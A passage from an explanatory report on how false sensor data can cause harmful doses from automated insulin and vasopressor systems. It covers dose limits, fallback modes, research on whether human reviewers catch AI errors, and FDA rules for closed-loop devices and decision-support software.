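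*Real-Time Model-Based Fault Detection of Continuous Glucose Sensor Measurements* (2016) reports a method that detected 155 of 184 sensor failures in data from 51 people, after an average of 2.8 minutes. A pump that doses every five minutes could often act on such a warning before its next dose.

Meals take longer to recognize. *Performance of continuous glucose monitoring-based meal detection algorithms in young healthy adults* compares nine algorithms on 216 meals. The most sensitive found 90% of the meals but took 59 minutes on average and raised 2.4 false alarms a day. The one with the fewest false alarms raised 0.12 a day but found only 49% of the meals. These algorithms are designed to detect meals rather than faults, but a pump has to distinguish between the two. It may make seven to twelve dosing decisions before a meal detector responds.

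High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee better treatment. In the meal-detection studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, high sensitivity didn't consistently increase time in range, and the harm from false alarms depended on whether the system limited its insulin doses.

### What dose limits can and cannot do

A dose limit works even when nobody has noticed the error. A cap on single doses stops one false reading from triggering a large correction, but many small doses can still add up to too much. A pump that gives 0.3 units every five minutes never exceeds a cap of 2 units per dose, yet it delivers 3.6 units an hour. Designers therefore also need to limit the total dose over several hours.

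Limiting how fast the dose can change gives more time to catch an error before the patient receives much excess drug. Suppose falsely high glucose readings would make an insulin pump raise its rate from 1 to 4 units an hour, but the rate can rise by only 0.2 units an hour every five minutes. Reaching 4 takes 75 minutes, and in that time the pump gives 2 extra units instead of 3.75. The limit should apply only to increases, because a pump needs to be able to cut insulin immediately when glucose falls.

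Dose limits mainly disadvantage people who need a lot of insulin. Suppose one unit lowers someone's glucose by only 10 mg/dL, their true glucose is 300 mg/dL and their target is 110. They need 19 units, and with a cap of 2 units an hour, the last dose would come nine hours after the first. A limit on the daily total can cause similar problems during illness. If someone who usually takes 40 units a day suddenly needs 80, a cap at 150% of the usual amount leaves them 20 units short.

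Designers can adjust the cap to each patient, for example by allowing at most the dose that would lower that person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. This is fairer than a single cap for everyone, but it depends on the patient's settings being correct. A clinician could also approve a temporary increase in the cap during illness.

GlucOS uses a more flexible limit. A simple controller calculates a conservative dose, and a predictive model may exceed it by at most three hours' worth of background insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues tested this on 21 simulated patients with a malicious model that gave ten times the intended dose. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL the whole time, which would probably have killed them. With the limit, their glucose was in range 78% of the time.

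The limit also made the predictive model less effective when the model was working properly. Time in range fell from 93.5% to 92.9% in adults and from 86.6% to 85.4% in children. In adolescents, it fell from 85.2% to 82.4%, which removed most of the model's advantage over the simple controller alone (82.0%).

Limiting the model's dose based on what a simple, conservative controller would give protects patients from a bad model but not from a bad sensor, because the controller uses the same readings. If a glucose sensor reads 300 mg/dL instead of 120, the conservative dose rises and the limit rises with it. Only a limit that doesn't depend on the current reading would still protect the patient.

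### Choosing a safe fallback

After 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 insulin pump switches to a fallback mode that gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin. According to the FDA's summary, which Innolitics republishes, the pump also uses this mode while a new sensor warms up, and it resumes full automation when the sensor sends a valid glucose value.

Switching to background insulin when the sensor signal is lost is a good compromise because the wearer keeps getting some insulin, but the pump stops adding more based on old readings. Even background insulin can still be too much for someone who was already going low when the signal disappeared. False readings trigger this fallback only if the sensor recognizes and withholds them. If a sensor withheld readings for 45 minutes, about the average length of a pressure artifact, the pump would spend the last 25 minutes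 in fallback.

Manufacturers also have reasons to make safeguards less disruptive. In December 2025 the FDA cleared an Omnipod 5 update that lets wearers stay in automated mode after acknowledging a certain alert, according to documents reproduced by Innolitics (2025). The update also reduced the lowest available glucose target from 110 to 100 mg/dL. The lower target may well improve everyday control, but a sensor that reads 30 mg/dL too high is now enough to bring someone on the lowest target down to 70 mg/dL, whereas before the update it took an error of 40 mg/dL.

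Stopping the drug completely can also do harm. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes a child whose sensor gave falsely low glucose readings when pressed or cooled. The pump reduced or stopped insulin in response, the child's glucose often rebounded too high, and caregivers sometimes had to step in. Stopping norepinephrine can cause harm faster, because the drug wears off within minutes and the patient's blood pressure can collapse before a nurse reaches the bed. For a drug like that, holding the last safe rate and sounding an alarm will usually be the better fallback.

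In 2025, Tandem had to correct its Mobi insulin pump because the software could stop insulin over a fault that didn't exist. The software monitors the electric current through a small motor that vibrates to alert the wearer. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025), some software versions could wrongly detect a failure of this motor. The pump then stopped insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app, so the wearer also lost the readings that would have shown glucose rising.

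Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by November 4, 2025, and it offered a software update. The vibration motor doesn't deliver insulin, and the pump can also alert people with sound. Even if the motor really had failed, giving a warning and continuing background insulin would probably have been safer for most wearers than shutting down the pump.

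## Whether human review catches the error

When software misses a false reading, a person who approves or supervises the dose may still catch it. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. The reviewer sees evidence that is independent of the contaminated data.
2. The reviewer has time to act before the dose does harm.
3. The reviewer knows enough to doubt the dose.
4. The reviewer has the authority and the means to stop it.

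If each of these held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only 41% of the time.

Independent evidence matters because a dose can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL. If the chart correctly shows 120 and the software recommends 10 units of insulin, a nurse who knows the patient's usual doses can see the error. If the chart shows 300 and the software recommends 3.8 units, the dose follows correctly from false data. A nurse who repeats the calculation will get the same answer, and may approve the dose with more confidence than if she hadn't checked.

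Researchers have mostly tested whether people catch advice that is visibly wrong, so their results probably overstate how well human review would catch errors caused by contaminated data.

### Dosing advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test of dosing advice. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw a recommendation on a screen and chose again.

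The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received six, of which four were safe and two were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92%, but that figure also includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The colleague would probably have rejected the dose, though nobody tested this.

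Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of that was reasonable disagreement, since the doctors' own first choices varied widely for the same patient. But stopping so many safe recommendations would be a problem in a real hospital. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, doctors acting at these rates would stop about 30 of the 100, and at least 29 of those would be safe.

The screen also showed explanations, such as which measurements had most influenced the advice. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe but didn't look more at the explanations, the monitor or the chart. They had little need to, because an extreme dose looks wrong by itself. A dose based on a false reading might look normal, and the doctor could then find the error only by going back to the patient.

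Conditions in the simulation were also easier than on a real ward. The researchers planned about seven minutes per patient, put no time pressure on the doctors, and told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Every doctor also had to choose a dose before seeing the advice, which probably helped. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before making up their own minds.

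Nagendran and colleagues had earlier measured how much such advice changes what doctors prescribe. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each, some with a suggestion from the AI Clinician. Doctors who saw a suggestion prescribed fluid at rates that differed by an average of 90 milliliters an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patients without help. The difference was 85 when the suggestion came with an explanation, so explaining the advice made it no more influential. Doctors who called the explanations useful didn't follow the advice more closely, and experience made little difference.

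That study tested whether the software influenced doctors' doses, not whether the changes were safe. The patient data were real, the researchers planted no errors, and some of the changes may have been improvements. Still, a doctor who moves toward the software's dose when the data are right will presumably do the same when they are wrong. An explanation wouldn't help much in that case. For the 3.8 units, it would give the glucose as 300, which accurately describes how the software arrived at the dose and makes the dose more convincing.

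### Trials of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, tested for it in 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, doctors whose version of the chatbot contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose version had none.

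A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy for automation bias on 72 doctors using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. The remedy combined a reminder of how accurate the model usually is with a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

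This is an inexpensive and promising way to catch visibly wrong advice, but it would do much less against a false potassium result. If the case lists a false value of 4.4, the three other models receive the same value, and the light would probably turn green.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They could see the true images throughout, along with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

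*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports contrary evidence from a randomized trial with real patients, in which doctors in some groups could see a chatbot's assessments. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the assessments and found that the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot were practically indistinguishable. This is reassuring about everyday use, but the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

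The table groups these experiments by the kind of error they tested. It includes the simulation of a glucose flush in an arterial line, which involved no AI.

| Experiment | What reviewers faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Visibly wrong doses, true data | Doctors stopped 83% |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Ordinary AI doses, true data | Doses shifted, with or without explanations |
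| 2025 trial with GPT-4o | Wrong diagnostic advice, true data | Scores fell |
| 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1 | Wrong diagnostic advice, true data | Warnings raised scores by 7.6 points |
| Mammogram experiment | Wrong ratings, true images | Accuracy fell to between 20% and 46% |
| Arterial-line simulation | False glucose results | 2 of 20 staff noticed the cause |

Only the arterial-line simulation used false data, and 10% of the 20 staff noticed the cause. The study was small and tested a different task, so the gap between 10% and 83% doesn't measure how much harder false data are to catch. But the staff could have read the label on the bag, which a doctor approving doses from an office can't do.

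### Three hundred approvals a day

Suppose a clinician approves insulin changes for patients who use an app at home, and 300 proposals arrive each day. Reviewing them would take 100 minutes at 20 seconds each, but 35 hours at seven minutes each, the time allowed in the simulated ward.

One of the patients has a glucose sensor that reads 50 mg/dL too high. The app proposes 2 more units of long-acting insulin, and a few days later another 2. Each proposal is small, follows the protocol, and comes with a reading that is still above target. After five approvals the patient is taking 10 extra units a day, though no single decision looked like a mistake. On Liu and Liu's scale this would count as human-confirmed execution, which they say requires authorization to be "explicit, informed, case-specific." Twenty seconds is hardly enough time for an explicit approval to also be informed.

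Evidence on warnings suggests that clinicians become less likely to accept them as their number grows. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting one fell by 30%, so three more would cut it by about two thirds. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

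Clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when they received more of them per visit and when more of them repeated earlier alerts about the same patient. The data did not support some other common explanations: clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, and new reminders did not lose their effect over time. The clinician with 300 proposals has both a high volume and many repeats, since many of the proposals will be near copies of last week's. The findings suggest that showing fewer proposals would help more than hiring a second reviewer.

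Hospitals see similar behavior with other warnings. The meta-analysis in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug interaction warnings. Many overrides are right, because the doctor knows about the interaction and plans to watch for it. Estimates of the share that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, which is too wide a range to determine how much harm overrides cause.

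The override rate is even higher for pumps that deliver drugs through a drip. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13.7 million infusions from 2014 to 2020. The pumps gave about one alert for every three infusions, and staff overrode 96.4% of those they could override. The researchers, who work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, point out that many alerts concern ordinary dose changes. They had no data on whether any patients were harmed.

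These studies test whether people respond to a warning, which is easier than finding an error nobody has flagged. Contaminated data often produce no warning. If a nurse enters a patient's weight as 154 kilograms instead of 70, the pump divides the dose by the wrong weight, and a large overdose can appear within the limits.

### Who can stop the dose

A reviewer who spots an error also needs the power to act on it. Results from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai show how much the rules matter. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged as inappropriate in 2024.

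| Type of flag | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise it or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise it | 96.91% |

A gap between 1% and 97% is hard to explain without the rules, but they aren't the only cause, because the hospital presumably kept mandatory flags for clearer or more serious problems.

Pharmacists reviewed some of the warnings. If a pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription, just as if the pharmacist had approved it. This happened with 221 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent for review. Doctors could also override a pharmacist's objection by writing down a reason. They did so 60 times, and the system issued 58 of those prescriptions.

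Infusion pumps have hard limits, which staff can get past only by changing the dose or leaving the safety software. Souza and colleagues found that hard limits accounted for 68% of the alerts that led someone to reprogram the pump, although they made up less than a tenth of all alerts. Part of this difference comes from the study's method, because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a correction.

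### What supervision does to attention and skill

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which engineers call complacency. This is often reasonable. If one dose in 1,000 is wrong and each takes 20 seconds to check, a reviewer spends more than five hours on correct doses for every wrong one, and most people would use that time for other work. Trust can also grow quickly. In a simulation reported in *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management* (Rosen, Romig and colleagues, 2021), nurses trusted an automated insulin calculator about as much as their manual method at first, and significantly more after using it a second time. The calculator made no errors, so their trust was justified, but it would have grown just the same if the record had contained false glucose values.

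Supervisors can also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening to the patient and what is likely to happen next. Suppose a controller quadruples a patient's norepinephrine over an hour while the blood pressure on the screen stays near target. A nurse who only glanced at the pressure might not realize that the patient was getting worse, which would have been clear to a nurse making each increase by hand. If the sensor then fails, the nurse has to take over without knowing how the patient's condition has changed. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review, calls for standard records of failures and overrides in such systems, which would show how often supervisors step in and whether they do so in time.

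Skills fade more slowly. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* distinguishes "deskilling," in which people lose an ability, from "never-skilling," in which they don't acquire it. Medical Economics reports deskilling among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. This concerns diagnosis, and dosing may turn out differently. But never-skilling could plausibly happen to a family that has used an automated pump since a child's diagnosis. The parents may never have worked out a correction dose by hand, so they would have little sense of when 3.8 units is too much.

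### The supervisor who is asleep

A sleeping pump wearer is officially a human on the loop, but meets none of the four conditions when the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high and true glucose has fallen to 60. The screen shows 110, the alarm doesn't sound, and the low may soon become dangerous. The wearer may know a great deal about diabetes but isn't awake to doubt the reading or press the stop button.

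According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, low glucose is less likely to wake people with type 1 diabetes than to wake healthy people. The review cites a study from 2010, before automated pumps were on the market, in which lows occurred on 8.5% of nights and lasted 81 minutes on average. Patients and their families did not notice almost half of them.

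Even a correct alarm may not wake the wearer. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* notes that night alarms can disturb partners more than wearers, who often sleep through them. In interviews for *Adolescents’ and their parents’ experiences of using a closed-loop system*, a 14-year-old described sleeping through the first alarm a few times and waking only when it got louder. Parents in the same study liked being able to check a child's glucose on the handset at night without a finger prick, which lets everyone sleep. But the handset shows the same sensor reading that the pump uses, so parents who skip the finger prick lose an independent check on the sensor.

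Night supervision can save people when the sensor works. A parent interviewed for *Patients’ and caregivers’ experiences of using continuous glucose monitoring* heard an alarm at about 11 p.m. and found that her child's glucose had dropped to 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL). She had planned to test an hour later and believed the child could have died by then. If the sensor had read 50 mg/dL too high, it would have shown 90 mg/dL and the alarm would not have sounded.

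### The case for fewer approvals

People who favor automation can fairly point out that humans dose on contaminated data too. Nurses and doctors gave the insulin in the arterial-line deaths, and doctors raised warfarin doses because they relied on readings from a faulty meter. Requiring a human to approve each dose would bring back a safeguard that failed in those cases.

Humans also make mistakes when the data are right. Rosen and colleagues asked 20 intensive-care nurses to adjust insulin infusions with a paper protocol and with the automated calculator. The nurses set a wrong rate in 20 of 120 scenarios by hand. They made no dosing errors in another 120 with the calculator, and they finished in 54 seconds on average instead of 83. The simulation left out the second nurse who normally checks the manual calculation at the hospital, but the researchers note that staff often skip this check.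 *Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm*, a study of real patients, found that staff had departed from the prescribed insulin rate before 40% of the episodes of markedly low blood glucose under the new algorithm.

This is strong evidence for letting software do the arithmetic, but weaker evidence for letting it act alone on whatever reading it receives. If the glucose values in Rosen's scenarios had been false, the calculator's 120 answers would have been correct for those values but not for the patients' actual glucose levels.

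Approval also takes time that some patients don't have. Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011), in *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, simulated a patient who lost two liters of blood in 20 minutes. A closed-loop system began giving fluid significantly earlier than 20 anesthesiologists did. Insulin pumps make too many adjustments for anyone to approve each one. A single pump would need 288 approvals a day, and a rule requiring them would in practice ban the pumps and take away their benefits.

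Reviewers can also make good advice worse. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. One reason is that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. This distrust may explain why doctors in the simulated ward stopped 29% of safe recommendations.

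These arguments make a good case against having a person approve every dose. They are much less persuasive against other kinds of human involvement, because a person can go and get a new measurement, which the software usually can't. A nurse who doubts the pressure from an arterial line can put a cuff on the patient's arm. Keith's overdose ended after a nurse starting the day shift looked at the bag, not after someone studied the glucose chart more carefully.

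The clinician with 300 proposals could instead spend the same 100 minutes phoning 20 patients, at five minutes each, to ask for a fingertip test. If one of the 300 patients has a badly biased sensor, choosing the 20 at random gives only a 7% chance of finding it. Choosing the patients whose insulin dose has risen most since their last blood test should do considerably better, since a sensor that reads too high keeps pushing the dose up.

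## What the US Food and Drug Administration requires

The FDA has no general rule that a person must approve each dose an automated device gives. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) explains the agency's regulation for insulin-dosing software, which covers devices that "automatically calculate drug doses" and command a pump to deliver them. None of the regulation's many conditions requires a person to approve individual doses. Control-IQ, the first product in this category, can therefore adjust insulin all night as its wearer sleeps.

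The FDA's requirements about users mostly concern preparation. A manufacturer of insulin-dosing software must run a study showing that the intended users can operate it safely, and must have a training plan for patients and clinicians.

### What is binding and what is advice

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's regulations under it are binding, but the agency's guidance documents mostly aren't. The word "should" in guidance means that the FDA recommends something but doesn't require it, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. However, companies need the FDA's permission before selling most closed-loop devices, so a company that ignores the guidance will probably have to explain why.

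The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and class III is the highest. (For recalls, class I is the most serious.) A new type of device automatically starts in class III, whatever its actual risk. Its manufacturer can ask the FDA to put it in class II instead. If the FDA agrees, it sets special controls, which are binding requirements for that type of device. Later manufacturers can use a simpler application, called a 510(k), to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

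Tandem made such a request for Control-IQ in July 2019, and the FDA agreed five months later. A similar product that doesn't meet the special controls would go back to class III and need full approval.

Manufacturers must also have a documented process for controlling a device's design. Since February 2026, the FDA's regulation on this has incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality standard. However, most of the FDA's detailed advice on closed-loop hazards is not binding.

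### The special controls for insulin-dosing software

Many of the special controls cover how the sensor, the software and the pump connect, because they often come from different companies. The software must pair securely with the other devices and exchange data accurately. Unless the FDA accepts an alternative, the software may take glucose readings only from sensors that meet a separate accuracy rule and may command only pumps cleared for this use. The companies also need a plan for who investigates problems and reports injuries, because otherwise each could assume that another had reported a bad dose.

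The manufacturer has to show that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and when it comes back. Tandem's recall of February 2025 involved pump software that misread glucose trends after a gap in the sensor's signal. The requirement was already in force, so either the company's tests didn't include that case or they didn't reveal the fault.

The software must also keep operating safely when it receives data outside specified limits. This requirement should cover a reading in the wrong unit, but not a plausible false reading of 250. Under a broader requirement, the manufacturer must show that all hazards are adequately controlled, which could include plausible false readings. But the manufacturer proposes the controls, and the FDA decides whether they are enough.

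The software must record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Glucose readings aren't on this minimum list, although investigators would need them to work out whether a false reading caused an overdose. Pumps commonly store them anyway.

Some of the controls protect patients whose readings are correct. The clinical data must represent the people who will use the device, and the label must rule out use in children unless there is evidence that the device is safe for them. The FDA can also require a manufacturer to collect data after the device goes on sale to look for rare injuries, as it did with Control-IQ.

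### How accurate the glucose sensor has to be

The accuracy rule for sensors that feed dosing software came from the FDA's 2018 review of the Dexcom G6. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a clinical study that compares sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The table shows how many readings in adults must be close to the laboratory value.

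| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Share within the tighter limit | Share within the looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| All readings | More than 87% within 20% | No requirement |

These percentages apply to the lower confidence bound, a low estimate that allows for chance variation in the study. If a study had 1,000 independent readings below 70 mg/dL, about 87% of them would have to be within 15 mg/dL for the bound to exceed 85%. The Dexcom G6 barely met this requirement, at 85.4%.

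The rule requires that the sensor never read above 180 mg/dL when the laboratory value is below 70, or below 70 when the laboratory value is above 180. The rule also limits false trends. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

These requirements are demanding for a sensor that people wear at home, but they still allow some dangerous readings. For example, neither ban covers a reading of 300 when true glucose is 120, which is an error of 150%. A sensor could still pass if such readings were rare enough in its study. A pump receives 288 readings a day, so if 1% were this wrong, it would receive about three of them a day.

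The percentages also combine readings from many sensors. Suppose a study includes 200 sensors that each provide the same number of readings, and one always reads 80% too high. It contributes only 0.5% of the readings, so the design could still pass if the other 199 were accurate. But a pump that relied on that sensor and had a target of 110 would hold the wearer's true glucose at about 61.

The study tests sensors before the product goes on sale. After that, the manufacturer needs controls to ensure that the sensors it releases meet the same specifications. Abbott recalled FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors because of a problem it traced to one production line, which shows that such controls can fail.

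Sensors must also perform acceptably when a patient has taken medicines or supplements that could interfere with the reading, at levels reasonably expected in users. Some cleared sensors still give wrong readings with certain drugs, such as hydroxyurea.

### Advice for closed-loop devices in general

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers many kinds of closed-loop devices, including machines that control anesthesia, oxygen and blood pressure. In it, the FDA recommends that manufacturers design for the moments when a person has to take over, and test whether people can do it. The FDA doesn't ask for a person to approve each adjustment.

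Automation should start only when the device has enough information about the patient. When automation ends, the device should show the user what they need to know to continue safely. In the guidance's example, a sensor comes loose and the device enters a fallback mode that delivers the drug at a preset rate. The device should then show why it switched, how much drug the patient has had, how the vital signs have changed, and how to fix the problem. Before automation resumes, it should prompt the user to enter any drug they gave in the meantime, so that this counts toward its dose limits.

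If a fallback mode depends on a person, the manufacturer should consider how quickly that person can react. Suppose a patient's blood pressure becomes dangerous three minutes after a pump stops adjusting norepinephrine, but nurses in a test take five minutes to reach the bed and reprogram the pump. An alarm alone would then not be enough, and the pump would need a fallback that keeps the patient safe for longer.

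The FDA also suggests limits on the size of doses, on how fast they change, and on the total given over time, including drug that hasn't acted yet. The device should warn the user when it is close to its limits, for example if it has delivered the drug at the maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. This warning would help with a sensor stuck on a high value, but not with one that always reads 50 mg/dL too high, because its readings would still reach the target.

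Manufacturers should consider a sensor's accuracy, delays, and drift, and interference from other treatments. The FDA notes that some devices may need to monitor the sensor for faults and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode. It leaves manufacturers to work out which devices need this.

Automated dosing can hide a patient's decline by keeping readings steady, so the FDA recommends showing current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary. It also recommends a log that includes mode changes and how often clinicians intervened, which would help investigators after an injury.

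The FDA's most useful advice for judging human oversight concerns human-factors testing, which examines how people use a device. If the instructions rely on users to recognize a developing danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The tests should also look for complacency and automation bias. The FDA warns that a simulation may not reveal these problems, so some devices may need testing in real use. It adds that trainees may benefit from practicing with failed automation and missed alarms.

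That is a much better standard than just naming a human supervisor. But a manufacturer could test only how users respond to alarms, and a falsely high glucose reading prevents the low-glucose alarm from sounding. A test of contaminated data would have to give users a believable false reading and measure how many check it.

### The standard behind the advice

Much of the guidance refers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing medical closed-loop controllers. The FDA takes its definition of fallback mode from the standard and recommends that manufacturers follow it, or an equivalent method, for instructions, usability, alarms, logging and fallback modes. It also recommends the standard's measures of controller performance, such as how long the controller takes to reach the target, how far it overshoots, and how far from the target it settles.

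If the sensor is biased, a tester can't judge how far from the target the device settles without knowing the patient's true value. In a simulation the tester can see both the reading and the true value, which is a good reason to use one. The FDA describes a method that connects the real device to a simulated patient and runs it in real time. Its examples of faults to test include sensor noise, lost signals and pump failure. A careful manufacturer would also test a lasting bias, but the guidance doesn't specify how large a bias the device should withstand.

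The guidance isn't intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, but the FDA recommends that manufacturers discuss learned controllers with the agency in advance. It also recommends that they describe the model, how they trained it, and how they collected and labeled the data. This description could reveal that the patients in the training data differed from those the device is intended to treat, but it is less likely to reveal errors in the patients' records, such as a four-hour average that hides an hour of low blood pressure.

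### When decision support is not a device

Human review has a much larger role in the rules for decision support. In December 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It doesn't analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
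2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is the closest that federal device law comes to requiring human judgment about a dose. Software that fails it is still legal but counts as a device, so its manufacturer has to follow the device rules. In effect, the FDA more closely scrutinizes software that leaves less of the decision to a clinician.

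Whether software meets the criteria depends partly on how often it receives data. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyzes it is a device. The table shows how the FDA classifies some functions that involve drugs or fluids. The functions in the first two rows must also meet the fourth criterion.

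| What the software does | Device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | No | It gives a clinician relevant test results |
| Suggests several IV fluids based on a daily basic metabolic panel | No | It gives a clinician options |
| Checks glucose monitor readings every 30 minutes and notifies a clinician of possible lows | Yes | It analyzes a pattern, and the decision is urgent |
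| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient | Yes | The user isn't a clinician, and the decision is urgent |
| Recommends an antidote for likely digoxin poisoning | Yes | It gives a specific, urgent instruction |

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain the software's inputs, logic and testing in plain language. The software should also alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected values. This is good advice, but a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation without checking whether the data are true.

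In the IV fluid example, if fluid from a drip had contaminated the blood sample, a clinician could read the software's explanation, confirm that it used the reported sodium and glucose correctly, and still choose the wrong fluid. The software would meet the criterion because the clinician could follow its reasoning, even though nobody had checked the sample.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new decision-support guidance on January 6, 2026, and a corrected version on January 29. The previous final version was from September 2022, according to FDA slides.

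The main change concerns software that recommends a single option. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2022 version clearly treated a program as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list. Software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. This policy, which lawyers call enforcement discretion, doesn't change the law, and the FDA could withdraw it.

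The new wording is, as the blog puts it, "a bit confusing." The guidance also does not specify how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one, as the National Law Review points out. Suppose a program responds to a patient's INR of 1.7 with an instruction to raise the weekly warfarin dose by 10%. The developer might argue that its protocol allows only that answer, but a doctor might prefer to repeat the test first, which would be better if the result were wrong.

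The FDA also changed how it treats software for time-critical decisions. Under the 2022 version, such software automatically failed the third criterion. The January 6 version dropped most of that language but kept it in at least one place, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. According to the FDA's history of the document, the January 29 version is a minor correction that deletes the leftover reference. Summaries written before January 29 can therefore be wrong on this point.

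The FDA now considers urgency and automation bias under the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation. This makes little difference to insulin software. A hospital program that recommends one insulin rate for immediate use would probably still be a device, because the exception for software that recommends a single option applies only if the software meets the other criteria.

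The FDA also became more lenient about risk scores. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. The FDA says it will use enforcement discretion for some such products. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the new guidance isn't a fundamental shift toward deregulation. That is true of automated dosing, which the exclusion never covered.

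### Tampering and later changes to the software

A separate section of the Act, 524B, covers deliberate tampering with devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must design these devices to be reasonably secure, plan how to fix weaknesses found after the sale, and give the FDA a list of the software components.

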